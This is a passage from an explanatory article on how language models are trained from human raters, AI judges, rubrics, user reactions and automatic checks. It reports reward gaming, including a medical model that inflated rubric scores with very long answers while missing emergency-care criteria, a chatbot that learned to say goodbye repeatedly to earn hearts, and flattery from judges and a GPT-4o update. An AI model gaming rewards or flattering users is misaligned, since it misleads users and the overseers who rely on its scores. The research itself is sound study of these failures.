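| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average $U$ | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

Shopping is an easy case because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. A simulator would have to predict how a particular landlord would react to judge the message to the landlord in this way. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations. All the judgments used in training also came from a language model rather than people.

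There is some evidence of the same problem in real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead to actions at odds with their values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

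Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes preferred the riskier of two responses. However, they could rarely observe what users did after a conversation, and they note that some people may want to defer to an assistant.

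### Expert raters, more time and better sources

Developers can hire raters who know the subject, and this can change the labels. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* compared experts and crowdworkers who judged supportive conversations. The 2025 study found that in 48% of conversations where experts considered a response dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw it as validating or understanding. This doesn't mean that crowdworkers as a group were wrong half the time, because several people judged each response and a single dissenter was enough to count.

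Even experienced professionals can miss errors when they rate answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI asked contractors to review code with deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals, but still caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries used in the code, and some bugs were hard to find.

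Reviewing a whole dataset this thoroughly would be very expensive. At 50 minutes each, Anthropic's 118,000 helpfulness comparisons would have taken about 98,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work for one person.

Checking a single claim takes less time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini, using web searches. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict for each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. In a later round, when the group had more practice, individuals reached 82.7% without help. People in the later experiments also spent about twice as long on each sentence, so the extra time may explain part of the improvement.

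### AI critiques for raters

Another option is to have a language model point out possible errors and let the rater decide whether they are real. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to do this for code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs, which was easier because they already knew about at least one serious problem. OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

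When the errors were ChatGPT's own, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found problems outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless", and showed people the answers in which it reported a problem. People agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

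Critic models also report bugs that don't exist, which can mislead a rater who would otherwise have judged correctly. Contractors who edited the critic's draft wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but no more complete than the critic's own. Their reviews did include fewer invented or trivial problems than the critic's. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on assisted ratings produces a better assistant, and they warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

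Raters' accuracy also depends on the kind of help they get. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study showed people different parts of an AI model's work on the 280 sentences where the model was least certain. Search results and quotations from sources raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence made people more accurate when the model's own verdict was right, and no less accurate when it was wrong. When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they followed the verdict too readily, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better than without help.

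The researchers got the best results by accepting the model's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using the majority verdict of people who were given sources. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. For people with more practice, however, the sources no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the model's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Developers would therefore need to keep testing whether such help improves people's accuracy.

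Some teams already give annotators this kind of help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose human annotators used external tools and leading language models.

### Answers that a program can check

For some requests, developers can avoid the rater's limits by checking the answer automatically. Wen and colleagues' control experiment is direct evidence that this can work. Their main programming experiment, which also used an automatic reward but based it on only the two easiest tests, shows the danger of incomplete checks.

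Automatic checks work well for mathematics, code and precise formatting instructions. They can confirm that a link works, but not that the linked page supports the claim it is cited for. They are little help in judging whether a message to a landlord is too blunt.

### Why the problem grows

As a model improves, raters may miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Suppose that 20 of every 100 responses contain an error that raters notice and another 5 contain one that they miss, so raters catch 80% of the errors. If training then removes 18 of the noticeable errors and none of the hidden ones, the total falls from 25 to 7, but raters catch only 2 of those 7, or 29%.

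Raters' feedback now gives the model little information about how to fix the remaining errors. It can even make hidden errors more common if responses with these errors look more complete or certain than correct ones. But the example also shows that the share of errors raters catch can fall without the model learning to mislead anyone.

As models surpass more of their raters, raters become unable to check answers in more subjects. McAleese and colleagues argued in 2024 that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate models' answers without help. They expected models and critics to keep improving, while human intelligence would not. In the fact-checking study, the AI model was more accurate than people overall, and people did better only on the 15% of sentences where it was least confident. Hiring experts helps for a time, but fewer people qualify as the questions get harder.

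### Requests that raters can still judge

Raters can check the responses to many everyday requests. If a user asks for a friendlier email, a shorter paragraph or a name for a cat, the rater can see everything that matters in the response. DeepMind researchers point out that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about what people prefer.

Even the answer to a simple request can include a claim that a rater can't check. If a tenant asks for help writing to their landlord about a repair, any rater can see whether the message is polite, names the fault and asks for a repair date. But if the message also says that the tenant is allowed to stop paying rent, the rater needs to know the local law or have time to look it up.

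## Replacing or supplementing paid raters

Paid raters are slow and expensive, and they can't check every answer, so developers use other sources of feedback alongside raters or instead of them.

| Source | What it takes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | A prompt and two responses | A comparison |
| Rubric | A prompt, a checklist for it and one response | A score built from many small verdicts |
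| Users' reactions | Conversations in a live product | A predicted chance that a user will react well |
| Automatic check | One response and a test | Pass or fail |

### AI judges of helpfulness

An AI model compares responses in place of a paid rater, and the rest of training stays the same. Anthropic's constitutional AI used AI preference labels only for harmlessness, but many teams now use them for helpfulness too.

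AI labels are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Comparing equal numbers of human and AI labels ignores this advantage, so *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared what the same money buys. It estimated the cost of a human comparison at $1.30, based on what an earlier red-teaming project had paid its crowdworkers. A synthetic comparison cost about one cent. To make each one, a small Llama model wrote a conversation as a random persona, then two candidate replies. A larger Qwen model judged the replies 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

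The researchers trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on each kind of data. Each model first imitated the preferred replies and then learned from the pairs through DPO. Another AI judge compared the finished models' replies with the preferred replies in Anthropic's helpfulness test set.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent on it. Spending more added little, and Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. The researchers suspect the extra examples contained little new information because they all came from one small model and one judge.

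By contrast, human comparisons from HelpSteer3 barely changed the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 comparisons, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On a second task, summarising Reddit posts, human data did worse than synthetic data at every budget. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

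One human source, SHP, did worse than no training at all. SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, but jokes and highly visible comments also attract votes, and forum comments aren't written like an assistant's replies. The result is a reason to be cautious with data that people produced for another purpose, but it is little evidence about paid raters who are given instructions.

The $1.30 estimate is probably too low for HelpSteer3, because three to five people judged each of its pairs and gave reasons. A higher price would favour synthetic data even more. But an AI judge scored the outcome, and it may favour the same kinds of responses as the AI judge that labelled the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues checked the scoring judge against two people, both co-authors, on 50 helpfulness comparisons. The judge agreed with one person on 72% of them and with the other on 76%,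 while the two people agreed with each other on 80%. With so few comparisons, each figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

### Small models that label only what they are sure of

A judge doesn't have to be a large model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in several datasets. These small models then labelled the remaining pairs, and the researchers trained larger policies on the new labels. They gave each pair a weight that depends on the gap between the small model's two scores:

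$$\text{weight} = 2\,\big(\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) - 0.5\big)$$

If the scores are equal, the weight is 0 and the pair has no effect. A gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91.

The researchers measured how often a separate preference model scored the trained policy's response above the same policy's response before preference training. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the rate was 72.7% for a small policy trained on the weighted labels and 70.2% for one trained on all the human labels. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the rates were 70.8% and 58.5%. In one test that combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the full set of human labels did better.

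The small models matched the human labels only about 64% of the time on helpfulness, so it is surprising that their labels worked so well. One likely reason is that the weights reduce the influence of close pairs, where human labels are also noisiest. Another is that a preference model scored the results. Each setting was also run only once, and the policies started from different versions, which makes their improvements harder to compare.

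Developers can also need fewer labels if they choose better pairs to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 models. A preference model estimated each response's score and how uncertain that estimate was, and the system sent only one pair per prompt for labelling. The best methods chose pairs likely to differ greatly in quality, and they matched or beat earlier approaches with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. The labels came from a large language model, so the saving may differ with human raters.

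### Turning a prompt into a checklist

An AI judge that gives only an overall verdict can be swayed by length or tone, and nobody can see which standard it applied. A rubric makes the standard explicit by listing weighted criteria for one particular prompt. A language model then checks a response against each criterion separately.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, describe a typical process. A small model first identifies the kind of task, and a stronger one writes the rubric from the prompt alone, before any responses exist. During training, a judge marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If $v_i$ is the mark for criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the rubric score is

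$$s_r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the tenant's message to the landlord, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the heating has been broken for a week | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks for a repair date | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Is polite but firm | 3 | Part | 1.5 |
| Offers times when the tenant is at home | 1 | No | 0 |

The message earns 11.5 of 14 points, a score of 0.82.

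A response can meet every criterion and still read badly, so the judge also gives the whole response a mark out of ten. Dividing by ten gives an overall score $s_g$, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + \alpha s_g}{1 + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the overall impression counts. With $\alpha = 1$ and an overall mark of 7, the message's reward is 0.76. The reinforcement learning algorithm uses this number exactly as it would use a preference model's score.

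Weng and colleagues used no human comparisons. Their full method, which also includes automatic checks, raised one judge's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark from 80.0% to 85.1%. Training four policies on its rewards raised their average scores on five writing and instruction benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

### Who writes the checklist

Having a model write the rubrics is cheap, but several 2026 studies found that the results are often poor. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write rubrics for 1,147 prompts without seeing the responses. They then asked language models to pick the better of two responses with no rubric, with the model's own rubric, and with the human-written one.

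| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The judges could apply a good rubric but struggled to write one. Depending on the method, model-written rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human list. Generating more rubrics for each prompt didn't help.

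In one example, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required the response to ask for the missing interest rate. The model's rubric required correct arithmetic, so the judge rewarded a response that assumed a rate of 3% and rejected the one that asked.

These pairs were deliberately hard. Many included a worse response that was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary requests. Results from other studies vary with the measure and the task. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics for health and research questions shared little wording with expert ones and matched them only moderately in meaning. But in *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated generated rubrics for AI agents' tasks only 0.2 to 0.4 points below expert-designed ones on a five-point scale. The generated rubrics mainly missed unusual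 cases, such as what an agent should do when a website limits its requests.

Developers can improve a rubric by testing it on real responses. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) applied each criterion to responses from a strong model and a weak one, and removed criteria that the weak model passed clearly more often than the strong one. They also had a model write a response that met every criterion, then looked for what it still lacked. They then ranked eight models' responses to the same prompts, once with the finished rubrics and once with expert-written ones. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, so they would put two responses in the same order roughly 65% of the time. The researchers, who work at Handshake AI, recommend that experts always review such rubrics.

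Another method learned rubrics from human comparisons, and they performed almost as well as human rubrics. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which criterion separates the chosen response from the rejected one in each of about 36,600 pairs from HelpSteer3. They pooled these criteria, learned a weight for each, and trained a selector to pick the six most relevant to a new prompt. On *RubricBench*, this raised a judge's accuracy from 59.0% with its own rubrics to 82.8%, almost equal to the 83.1% it reached with human rubrics. Safety was the main exception, at 83.8% compared with 92.5% with human rubrics.

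Nobody had to write these rubrics, but their criteria came from paid raters' choices. Some of *RubricBench*'s pairs also come from HelpSteer3, so even though Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, some of the test's preferences may still reflect the same raters' standards.

Experts can also write the rubrics themselves. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and it also improved on two benchmarks from other groups. The researchers work for Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the value of expert work.

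Their account shows why the work is hard to automate. Suppose a user is reading an economics article in Spanish and, while discussing it, asks for help with their Spanish. A literal rubric would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, so the rubric writers first write down what the user seems to want and why. They also test whether the AI judge interprets each criterion as intended. When one rubric required a poem to avoid alliteration, the judge flagged "his heart", and the writer had to define the term more exactly.

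### When a higher rubric score means a worse answer

Policies can exploit a rubric much as they exploit a preference model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies weighted sums as one cause, because a response can miss the most important criterion and make up the lost points by meeting several easy ones.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. Its score on rubrics of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether the response states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

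After training, the model's answers were four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying a referral in text. Length alone didn't explain the fall in score, because shortening answers by 42% barely changed it.

The remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. In the landlord example, the first two criteria could form a group worth ten points. A message that named the fault but didn't ask for a repair would then earn none of the ten points instead of five. The researchers also gave each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. With both changes, the physicians' score was 36.8, higher than with the plain sum but well below the untrained model's.

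A language model applied all these criteria, so the scores are not clinicians' judgments. The problem also depends on the subject, since two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers but almost always preferred the trained model's writing. For general requests, *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that training on model-written rubrics for 2,000 real user queries improved three policies, according to an AI judge.

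### Learning from users' reactions

An assistant's users know what they wanted, so using their reactions avoids making raters guess at someone else's intent. These reactions also cost almost nothing to collect. However, most users never react, and those who do may not be typical.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Meta, using the heart-shaped "love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot. They chose this reaction partly because people who used it more on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The researchers collected a million messages, selected so that 10% had a love reaction, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict how likely a response was to receive one, given the conversation so far. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot,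 the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in actual love reactions.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from preference models trained on paid annotators' choices, and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third reward, the predicted love reaction, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version of the policy answered at least a million prompts from real users.

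| Weight on love | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 love reactions per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Most of the gain came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The helpfulness score comes from a preference model and has no natural zero, so it's hard to say how much worse the responses would seem to a user after a 16% fall.

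The policy became more cheerful and learned to end conversations. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The policy with the highest weight on love reactions sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user's message was unclear. Both policies trained for love reactions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

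The reward also penalised justified refusals, because users rarely give love reactions to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the penalty. They suggest counting love reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high, but did not test this. A reward based on users' ratings probably contributed to flattery in a similar way in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

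### What a program can check

Automatic checks suit mathematics, code and precise formatting, and a correct program gives the same verdict every time, however confident the response sounds.

Weng and colleagues use such tests alongside their rubrics. A language model finds the requirements in a prompt that a program can verify, such as length limits, required or forbidden words and the number of items in a list, and writes a small program for each. Anything that depends on meaning stays with the judge. If $s_c$ is the share of tests that the response passes, the reward becomes

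$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

Suppose the tenant had asked for a message under 100 words. If the message meets the limit, its reward with $\alpha = 1$ is $(0.82 + 1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.84$. If it runs to 150 words, the reward falls to 0.51, which is still more than half the maximum because its other scores are high. Medical rubrics that add points together have the same weakness.

A response can also pass a test without being useful. Mehta and colleagues point out that nonsense can pass IFEval, a common test of instruction following, if it obeys rules such as avoiding commas. IFEval's 25 types of rule were chosen because programs can check them, and they don't cover most of what users want from a response.

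### What human comparisons are still used for

Large developers now use several of these substitutes. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, AI judges and programs have become practical sources of reward in large-scale training. This evidence doesn't show how many human comparisons these companies or their competitors still buy.

In these experiments, human comparisons provided the standard that cheaper methods applied to more examples. The small labelling models needed thousands of human labels before they could supply the rest. The most accurate automatic rubrics came from human comparisons, and Meta relied on paid annotators' choices to keep its policy helpful while training it to attract love reactions.

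AI judges may pass on human raters' biases, because they learned what a good response looks like partly from earlier human labels. The small labelling models, for example, learned from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, in which raters tended to favour responses that matched the user's views. Giving more weight to confident labels could even strengthen a preference that most raters share, because a model may be most confident about the features that raters rewarded most consistently.

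In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, general-purpose models acting as judges chose flattering responses much more often than people did. An AI judge's biases may therefore be worse than those of the raters it replaces.

The risk is greatest when AI models provide both the training labels and the final evaluation. If they share a bias, a policy that learns that bias will appear to have improved. New human comparisons can reveal the problem, though only for qualities that people can judge. Collecting enough for an evaluation also costs far less than collecting a full training set. At $1.30 per comparison, it would cost about $2,700 to have people judge all 2,048 test responses from one of the models in the fixed-budget study.
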